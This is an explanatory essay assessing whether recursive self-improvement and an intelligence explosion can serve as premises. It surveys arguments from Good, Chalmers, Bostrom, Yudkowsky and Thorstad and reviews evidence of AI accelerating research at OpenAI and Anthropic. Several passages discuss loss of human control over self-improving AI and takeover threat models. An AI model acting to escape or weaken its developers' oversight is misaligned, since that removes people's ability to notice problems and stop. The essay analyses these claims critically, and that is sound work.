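# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion as premises: what the evidence supports and what is missing

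## The claim, its origin, and what it means to take it as given

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement need not end in an intelligence explosion, though many people expect it to. AI systems could help build their successors for decades while progress continued at its old pace or slowed.

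The expectation of an intelligence explosion already influences donations and policy proposals. The blogger who introduced Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's essay, reported a "widespread belief" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists that self-improving AI will bring a "fast takeoff". Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion is weak, but he says the idea has had a significant effect on philanthropy, helping to move donations away from global health and development aid and towards preventing a catastrophe from self-improving AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI proposes that AI developers should have a duty to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

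Anyone who writes or judges an argument of this kind has to decide whether the coming of an intelligence explosion can be stated as fact or must be treated as uncertain. In the second case, the conclusions about laws, grants or research priorities can be no firmer than the premise.

### Good's "unquestionably"

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the claim. Its author, the British statistician I. J. Good, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence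 would fall far behind.

Good had made a similar argument three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good already used the word "unquestionably" here, to predict an "explosive development in science", meaning scientific progress far faster than any before. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also admitted that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there is none.

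Good's "unquestionably" applies to what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. He was much less sure that anyone would build one. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the sentence in which he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without such a machine, so Good's date was wrong, but his claim about what would follow from one remains untested.

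The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of who used which term, traces it to a 2007 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who did much to popularise the idea. Yudkowsky was describing a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two terms in his book *Superintelligence*, writing that recursive self-improvement might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion. Authors have since extended the meaning of both terms in several ways.

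Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, remarked that many had gone on to "question Good's unquestionable", and philosophers still dispute whether Good's conclusion follows from his premises. Yudkowsky thought an explosion likely, but treated it as a quantitative question. He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. With an average below 1, it would have died out. He used the reaction as a simple example of a feedback loop in which a single number determines whether the process keeps growing or dies out, and said he was not arguing by analogy.

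### How AI progress is made, and where AI enters

Good, and Yudkowsky in his early writing, pictured a machine redesigning itself, whereas the self-improvement loop people argue about today involves companies with thousands of employees and very large stocks of chips.

An AI model today is a vast set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers little by little, first until the model predicts text well and later until it completes tasks that earn a reward. How good the model becomes depends on data (the text, code and practice tasks it trains on), algorithms (the model's design and the recipe for training it) and compute (computing power). Researchers supply the ideas for better data and algorithms. When a new algorithm reaches the same capability with less training compute, they call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

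Companies use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model. Experimental compute tests ideas, usually on a smaller scale, because most ideas fail and testing each one in a full training run would take too much compute. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and the company's own staff. Companies can move chips quickly from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

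Turning an idea into a better model takes several steps of ordinary work. Somebody designs the change, writes tests to judge it, builds the software to try it at scale and looks for bugs. If the change works, it goes into the next large training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so speeding up one step may do little to speed up the whole process.

AI systems now take part in most of this chain, mainly as agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out a task over many steps, running code and reading the results. OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of that work, and were also giving researchers much more technical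 help and monitoring many more experimental runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The division of labour looks similar at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for defects. Claude can also match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In one project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, Claude-based agents designed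 every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and its staff in choosing goals.

Agents also blur the line between labour and compute, because a company that relies on them buys part of its research labour as inference compute instead of paying salaries. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counted in eight-hour days. That figure measures running time, not how much research the agents did, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's.

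AI systems do contribute to making better AI systems, so recursive self-improvement in the plain sense is under way. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet". An intelligence explosion would be a further step, and arguments about AI risk most often rely on this stronger claim.

### Four ways to use an uncertain claim

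A writer can use an intelligence explosion in an argument without asserting that one will happen. The writer can introduce the claim in at least four ways, which differ in what they allow the writer to conclude.

The boldest way to take the claim as given is to treat it as an *established premise*, one so well supported that it can be asserted without qualifying the conclusion, as in "Because an intelligence explosion is coming, governments must set up an emergency authority now." Such a premise doesn't have to be proven, since people sensibly rely on many claims that could in principle turn out to be false. But someone who argues this way doesn't warn readers that the conclusion would lose its support if the premise failed, so the premise must be well enough supported to make that warning unnecessary.

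A *working assumption* requires much less. The writer adopts the claim for a limited purpose and then drops it: "For this exercise, suppose that an intelligence explosion begins in January, and see which agencies would notice." The exercise might show that no agency has access to the relevant data, which would be true whether or not an explosion ever happens. Sceptics also make working assumptions. Thorstad grants "for the sake of argument" that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level, because he disputes the assumption of rapid growth after that. Citing him as having established either point would be a mistake.

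A *conditional premise* makes the uncertainty explicit, as in "If an intelligence explosion happens, yearly safety inspections will come too late." The writer claims that inspections would come too late in an explosion, but takes no position on whether one will happen. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known example in 2010, which Cunningham includes in his list: "If there is AI+, there will be AI++." AI+ stands for AI above the human level and AI++ for AI far above it. This sentence alone is not a prediction. Chalmers predicted AI++ by adding a separate premise, that there will be AI+, and anyone who relies on his argument has to defend both premises.

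Finally, the claim can enter as a *weighted possibility*, with a stated probability: "There is a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years, so part of the budget should go to preparing for it." The one-in-five is invented for the example, but it serves to show the arithmetic. Let E be an intelligence explosion within ten years, and let C be the outcome that yearly inspections come too late. Then

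P(C) = P(C | E) × P(E) + P(C | not E) × P(not E)

where P(C | E) is the probability of C if E happens. Suppose that inspections would come too late in nine cases out of ten with an explosion, and in one case out of ten without. The probability that they come too late is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26. That may be quite enough to justify a change in the inspection regime, since a one-in-four chance of serious harm is worth paying to avoid. It is still a long way from 0.9, the figure that the conditional premise supplies when one forgets the condition.

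### The dropped "if"

The typical error in this subject is to quote a writer's conclusion without the condition it depends on.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that authors frequently omit the end of Good's most quoted paragraph. Good called such a machine, once built, "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge printed the proviso in 1993, but Yudkowsky in 2013 and Cunningham in 2026 both ended the sentence at "make". The proviso has no bearing on whether an explosion would occur. It limits Good's reassurance that human inventors could then retire, which reads as a promise when his doubt about control is left out.

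News reports can drop a hedge within hours. On 19 September 2026, Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by saying that the prospect of AI models teaching themselves autonomously "appears ever closer to reality". The same day, The News International's *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026), whose similar wording suggests a retelling, said the phenomenon was "now turning into a reality" because models had "started teaching themselves". The second report dropped an "appears" rather than an "if", but the effect on a reader is much the same, because it presents a prospect as something already happening.

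The damage is greater when somebody acts on the shortened version. Suppose a research group writes, "If an intelligence explosion begins, regulators will have weeks to respond." Its press release shortens this to "Regulators will have weeks to respond to advanced AI". A foundation then cites the press release in a memo and turns down a five-year training programme for inspectors, reasoning that it would finish too late. The foundation's decision takes an intelligence explosion as given, though nobody asserted that one would happen, and a critic who reads the memo will find no mention of an explosion to dispute.

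Sceptics can make the same mistake. "If experiments depend on scarce chips, extra AI researchers will add little" is also a conditional. A minister who hears only the conclusion will not know to check whether experiments depend on scarce chips.

An easy way to catch the error is to put the "if" back into the last sentence of an argument and check whether the recommendation still follows. "If an intelligence explosion begins, a five-year training programme will finish too late" is perhaps a reason to fund something quicker alongside the programme, but it is hardly a reason to cancel the programme unless someone also says how probable the explosion is and how valuable the inspectors would be without one.

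## Which version of the claim an argument needs

Stating an argument's premise as an "if" helps only when writer and reader agree on what the premise means. In autumn 2026 they often did not. In September Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, explained recursive self-improvement as a model building better versions of itself "without human guidance", and wrote that companies were getting close to this. In November the blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, wrote that a crude form was "already happening". Two days later Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, placed the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. All three had the same few companies in mind, but they used one term for claims that need different evidence.

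It helps to state the claim so that some observation could show it to be false. The table lists seven such statements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Version | Observed by December 2026? | What an argument can infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to AI research | Yes | Outsiders have reason to ask how companies use AI in research; nothing follows about speed |
| AI does all of the research | No | Human researchers no longer catch mistakes in the course of their work |
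| Progress accelerates | At one company, on well-specified tasks | Plans based on the old pace are out of date for tasks of that kind |
| The acceleration sustains itself with human labour and compute fixed | No | Freezing a company's staff and chips would not stop the speeding-up |
| Years of progress fit into months | No | Yearly inspections and ordinary law-making would come too late |
| Capability goes to infinity in finite time | No, and physical limits rule it out | Nothing about the real world |
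| AI becomes a general superintelligence | No | People lose their lead in every field, from medicine to military strategy |

The entry on acceleration is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator and had access to some of the company's internal data. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and adds that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work.

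A weaker version of the claim does not imply the next stronger one. For instance, AI research could be fully automated without getting any faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with AI systems that did exactly the same work for the same money, it would have automated its research, but its models would improve no faster than before. The paper objects to Good's word "unquestionably" on similar grounds, since no explosion follows if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

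Acceleration needn't involve a self-sustaining loop, since a company can speed up by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can produce it without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Naam disputes this version of the claim. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but denies that the loop is strong enough to keep itself going. In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that the feedback was too weak for this, though getting stronger.

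Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be slow. If capability grew by 10 per cent one year, 11 per cent the next and 12 per cent the year after, with the same staff and chips, that would qualify, but nobody would call it an explosion. The acceleration could also be brief, for example if software already got half the possible work out of a chip and so could double its efficiency only once.

Unlike the other versions, the claim about general superintelligence concerns breadth of ability as well as speed. General superintelligence might arrive after decades of steady progress, without an explosion. An explosion might also produce systems that far outdo people at software and mathematics but remain mediocre at much else.

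### Three published definitions

The term "intelligence explosion" is no more settled. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion in this sense, but hold that one in Cunningham and colleagues' sense is impossible, because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

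Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for policy because institutions plan by the calendar. But it is harder to test than it looks, because "years of advances" needs both a baseline and a unit. They use today's pace as the baseline, so at ten times that pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. They leave the unit open. A measure of AI progress should count both systems that do new things and systems that do the same work more cheaply, but they say it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. In a note, they leave a precise test for an intelligence explosion to future work. They do say that an explosion from better software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration, which is the weaker claim.

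Following an earlier collection of essays, Thorstad says a singularity hypothesis has to specify a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which keeps growing exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny.

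"Accelerating" growth can mean that the absolute increases get bigger or that the percentage rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows by larger amounts, but by 100 per cent each time. Such growth can be too slow for an explosion. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most authors have meant hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In Bostrom's model, intelligence has doubled by 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

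The choice of scale matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and they define capability as the exponential of that index. By this definition, the capability of a model series that gains the same number of points every year is growing exponentially. Someone who measured capability in points would call the same growth linear. Neither description is wrong, so the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until its author names the scale.

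Thorstad also requires the growth to last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad doubts that machines will come to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. That claim is so ambitious that his objections to it do not automatically apply to weaker versions. Chan and colleagues would presumably count it as an explosion if AI made five years of ordinary progress in four months and then slowed down. A critic who cites Thorstad against them has to show that his reasons also apply to a short burst. Some of them may, such as the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

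### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, a fair question while people still choose the research problems and judge the results. Automating any part of that work requires a substitute for human judgement, and Salvaggio argues that the self-improvement loop can be no better than its substitutes. There is a good substitute for judging code, because a program can run tests and check whether they pass, but there isn't a good one for deciding which hypotheses are worth testing.

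Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could engineer the experiments, but they did not act on feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed.

One possible answer is that the exact meaning of "self" does not matter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word "in a purely structural way", to mean that the output of the process is fed back into it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. On this reading, the self is the whole company, including its staff and chips, which is a fair use of the term but makes the claim a modest one. *How Could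 AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that increasing AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process, and asks writers to specify how much people are involved and where.

The answer matters most for conclusions about control. If the company is what improves itself, its staff can still notice that something has gone wrong and stop. Anyone who warns that people are about to lose that chance has to show that AI systems are taking over the work of noticing problems and deciding what to do about them. The amount of code AI writes is not enough to show this. Salvaggio's objection is therefore a serious objection to claims of full automation. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that progress has accelerated, because a company can double its pace with people still involved in every part of the loop.

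Technical papers use the term even more broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found "self-improvement" used both for a model that revises its own draft answer and for a system that conducts AI research by itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a stricter scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On that scale, weak self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The paper finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) takes a suitable test from earlier work, in which an independent party compares successive generations on similar budgets to see whether the successors are better.

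### From checkable tasks to every task

Much of the recent progress comes from a training method that has a model attempt problems, checks its answers with a program, and reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Salvaggio points out that this method works where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and that progress there does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

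Even writers who expect superintelligence soon give evidence of this gap. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, observes that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but cannot ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Linch concedes that the same systems cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business on their own. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

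Patel's reply, at least for AI research, is that mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want recipes that measurably train better models, and a system that keeps combining known ideas may find plenty of those. This is a reason to expect AI to automate AI research, but Patel concludes that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. That would require the automated research to also produce abilities that no program can easily check. He later grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive.

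### A worked example

Linch's primer is short and ends with advice to policymakers, so readers can easily see which version of the claim each part needs. Linch writes that METR found Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, and that companies "may soon see a future 4x speedup, then 8x". Linch argues that this makes it increasingly plausible that AI will surpass humanity in any cognitive domain by 2027, so governments should consider pausing or pacing frontier AI.

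METR's finding supports the claim that progress has accelerated at one company on well-specified tasks. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The limit to well-specified tasks is easy to leave out. Scripps News omitted it in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which described Anthropic as developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

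Linch's conclusion needs two stronger versions of the claim. The 2027 date depends on an acceleration that keeps compounding, and "any cognitive domain" means general superintelligence. METR's result establishes neither. Frontier companies have also been adding people and chips, so the result does not isolate a self-sustaining loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but that does not show the speed-up would have happened with compute held fixed.

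The primer merges a weaker claim with a stronger one in its first sentence, which describes recursive self-improvement as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration, where current AI accelerates" the training of future models. METR's findings fit the second half of that description, but the first half is the claim in dispute. Philosophers call this equivocation. A term changes meaning partway through an argument, and evidence for one meaning is taken as evidence for the other.

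The step from 2x to 4x and 8x is also hard to reconcile with another part of the primer. Linch cites an estimate that AI has sped up research work about tenfold, and explains that this only doubled the pace of overall progress because research has steep diminishing returns. If that relation held, quadrupling the pace would take a hundredfold speed-up of research work, and an eightfold pace would take a thousandfold one. Better models might achieve that. Linch's stated reason for expecting more is that today's systems already help so much despite being far from general. This makes some further speed-up likely but does not show that the pace of progress will keep doubling.

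Linch does hedge with "may", and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Linch also says that even if the doubling is a one-time jump, extrapolation gives superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. That argument doesn't need the runaway loop, but it still has to generalize from well-specified tasks to all tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the same report to "full RSI" in perhaps less than a year, but calls the extrapolation naive and says the estimates could be wrong.

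Several of Linch's recommendations need only the weaker version of the claim. If AI has doubled the pace at even one leading company, and that company has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, governments have good reason to demand the evidence and to place independent evaluators inside such companies. The case for a pause depends more on the runaway loop. To argue for a pause from METR's finding, Linch would have to say that superhuman AI could arrive by 2027 if the speed-up keeps compounding and spreads beyond well-specified tasks, and then say how likely each condition is.

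## Whether the claim can be shown by reasoning alone

Linch argued from a measurement, but the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion rest almost entirely on ideas about what intelligence or design is. If one of them succeeded, a writer could treat the explosion as an established premise without waiting for data.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good first inferred that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, which is reasonable. Chalmers (2010) lays out the next steps in *The Singularity*. The machine can design a better machine than people can. If people designed it, it can therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The result is a series of ever better machines, but Good gave no reason to think that each would be much better than the last or arrive quickly.

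A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences exposed this gap with a parody, which Chalmers retells in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Suppose we teach somebody to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody expects one, perhaps because pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. An advocate can answer that AI design is different, but that is a claim about AI and brains that isn't part of Good's reasoning.

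Chalmers's version has three premises. The first is that human-level AI will exist, probably within centuries. The second is that AI+ will follow within decades, and the third is that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is motivation, since people or machines may choose not to build a successor.

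Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he points out that programmers can improve almost any program. The explosion comes from the third premise. If each system can build a successor that is better by at least some fixed ratio, the series eventually passes any given level. This step assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

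Even if every machine designs a more intelligent one, how far intelligence grows depends on the size of the successive gains. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

The proportionality thesis is an empirical claim, and Chalmers offers very little evidence for it. He remarks that a fairly small advantage in design capacity allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more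 intelligent but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers conceded in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument for the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

Chalmers did find ways to weaken the premise. It need only hold for one class of systems and for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred. It could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence, provided that better programmers build better programmers and that some ability people care about rises as well. This version fits today's AI companies much better than Good's does, but it adds a second empirical premise, because programming ability might explode without improving scientific or social judgement. Chalmers also points out that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled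 one, such as a logarithmic measure. An advocate therefore has to choose a measure, defend the choice, and check how systems score on it.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence (I) changes. O is *optimisation power*, the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. R is *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is close to a definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how O and R behave.

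Bostrom expected O to rise with I once a system does most of the work of improving itself. If we set O equal to I for simplicity, the outcome depends only on R. Every case in the table starts from I = 1 and grows at the same initial speed.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Shape of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | Hyperbolic, infinite at time 1 | Just under 1 |
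| Stays constant (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | Exponential | 6.9 |
| Rises slowly (R = √I) | dI/dt = √I | Quadratic | 61 |
| Rises in step with intelligence (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | Linear | 999 |

If the unit of time is a year, the same feedback loop takes between one year and a thousand years. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a sceptical reply to Bostrom, contrasts constant with rising recalcitrance to argue that self-improvement need not produce an explosion.

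Bostrom's model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months requires the first row. He supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, each unit of intelligence must be getting easier to gain. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because chip makers had to expand their research enormously to keep the doublings coming, and that intelligence has not grown as fast as transistor counts. The history supports Thorstad on this point. His correction removes Bostrom's support for the first row, but it does not establish which row describes AI research.

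Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, a new human-level system might improve quickly by reading a huge library or moving to more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of his chapter, one participant answered that such gains come only once and that developers would probably have used them up before reaching human level. That is roughly what happened with reading, since companies trained models on much of the internet's text well before the models were useful as researchers. The participant added that a weak case for Bostrom's claim doesn't make the claim false.

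### Yudkowsky's returns

Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. He set out three possible answers and gave an argument from experience for each.

In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns are too small to sustain the loop. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so *w* units of work might return only log *w*. In base 10, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 3. If it then invests 1,003, it gets back 3.001.

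In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and for decades it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would add more such agents. Yudkowsky cites a prediction by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

Yudkowsky defends the third possibility, the explosion. His main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently did not get drastically harder. He also argues that the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use those inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could use what it invents to improve itself.

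The argument assumes without proof that what was easy for natural selection will be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Another weakness, which came up in the *Superintelligence* discussion of a similar argument, is that it is hard to know how strongly selection favoured intelligence at different times. If that pressure increased, progress could have stayed steady even as further gains became harder.

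Yudkowsky did not think reasoning alone could settle the claim. He noted that the physicist Enrico Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the Chicago pile would sustain a chain reaction, and that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly so well. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which rival curves history had already ruled out.

### Four reasons to expect a slowdown

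Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis combines a rule about evidence with four reasons why growth should slow.

He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are shrewder and live deeper. The difficulty comes from the research problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones will not remove it. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

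The best reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that progress also depends on how much research is done. Each researcher can discover less while total output rises, if the number of researchers grows fast enough, and in a self-improvement loop better AI models supply more research labour. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and also strengthens the benefits that one field's research brings to others. The paper derives a condition under which growth becomes explosive, so the dispute is over whether AI research meets that condition. Thorstad himself notes that many of his opponents' models already include diminishing returns.

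It is also unclear how much labour an extra copy of an AI researcher adds. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply to sceptics such as Thorstad, *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), assumes by default that research effort grows in proportion to the number of copies. When they presented the paper online, a reader objected that copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imagined talented engineer, Ava, could retrain and think of new things, whereas a company hiring more people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with all her blind spots built in. Kirk-Giannini agreed that proportional growth is not strictly a conceptual truth. An experiment could test whether growth is proportional by giving the same research problem to ten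 copies and then to a hundred.

Thorstad's next reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a job can be made instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the job gets at most ten times faster. That limit is a serious obstacle to growth by many orders of magnitude, but much less of one to an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, because at ten times today's pace five years of progress would take six months. If half the job couldn't be sped up, the most it could gain would be a doubling of speed, and the objection would succeed against their version too. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the work can't be sped up.

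The third objection is that growth has physical limits. Chips already have problems with heat, new factories cost billions, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits rule out infinite growth, but they would prevent a shorter burst only if they were close. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it. Slow factory construction is a good reason to expect delays in any explosion that needs more hardware, but not in one driven by better software alone.

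Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. But Thorstad challenges his opponents to supply a better measure, and this point about Elo ratings does not supply one. A better measure would have to track how much useful AI research a system can do.

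These replies work better for modest versions of the claim than for the one Thorstad attacks, and recent defenders have shifted toward those versions. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it, and faces weaker objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* (2026) concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, so Thorstad has largely won the argument over the extreme version. But the paper finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety. A writer who relies on the modest version can cite the paper for the view that it deserves serious attention, but calling a claim credible neither establishes it nor gives it a probability.

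### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim in a footnote as one with a low prior probability, which is the probability we should give it before seeing the specific evidence. Under this definition, the rule is ordinary probability theory. If a claim starts at 1 per cent, the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, just to bring it to even odds. If it starts at 20 per cent, a factor of 4 is enough.

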